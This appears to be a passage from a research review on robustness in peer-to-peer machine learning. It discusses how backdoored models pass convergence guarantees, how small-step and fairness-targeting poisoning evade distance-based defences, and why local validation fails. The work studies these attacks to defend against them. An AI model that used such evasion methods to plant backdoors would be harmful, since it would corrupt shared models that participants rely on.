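The convergence theorems limit the size of the gradient of the honest peers' average loss. That loss covers only the honest peers' data, which normally contains no images with an attacker's mark. A model with a backdoor can therefore meet the theorems' guarantee, with a low average loss and a gradient of zero, and still misclassify every marked image.

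Backdoors also spread through honest peers. In Gabrielli and Tolomei's experiments, honest peers who averaged in a malicious model partly acquired the backdoor and passed it on, so it reached peers with no Byzantine neighbours. They also cite earlier work by Syros and colleagues, who found that a backdoor's effectiveness in peer-to-peer learning depended on which peers the attacker had compromised.

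Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, consider rules that limit how far an update may be from a reference point. An attacker can still approach its goal in small steps. If its target is 50 away, it needs at least 50 rounds with a limit of 1, and at least ten with a limit of 5. A lower limit slows both the attacker and honest learning. They tested this on MNIST using clipping, with 18 honest peers and two attackers. At a limit of 5, honest peers learned quickly when nobody attacked, but the attackers could take over every model in under 50 epochs. At 0.5, the attackers made little progress, but the peers learned nothing in that time even without an attack.

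The paper concludes that distance-based rules can't provide robustness without giving up the benefits of collaboration. But its theorem shows only that a participant who could perfectly separate good updates from bad ones would already know enough to train the model alone. Convergence proofs don't require perfect separation, because they only bound the total harm. The argument about small steps also assumes that the honest peers' gradients don't pull the model back. They do if the change raises the honest peers' loss, but a backdoor may hardly affect that loss.

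A respectable average can also hide cruder damage. Raynal and Troncoso repeated a published experiment on predicting diabetes, with two attackers among ten participants. Under three robust rules, the final error rate was 32%, matching the best result in the original work. But the models had learned to predict "no diabetes" for every patient, which was usually correct because most test patients were healthy. *Fairis* (2026) describes a subtler attack that makes the model unfair to a particular group while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. Rules that compare distances don't detect it because the malicious updates lie within the normal range.

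Peers could instead test each update on their own data, but those with little data judge updates poorly. Raynal and Troncoso gave one participant 10% of the MNIST training images and had it judge updates by their effect on its own error. It accepted about a third of the updates that made the model worse, although nobody was attacking. With more data its judgement improved, but it had less to learn from the others. The test also cannot detect a backdoor unless the participant's own data happens to contain the attacker's mark.
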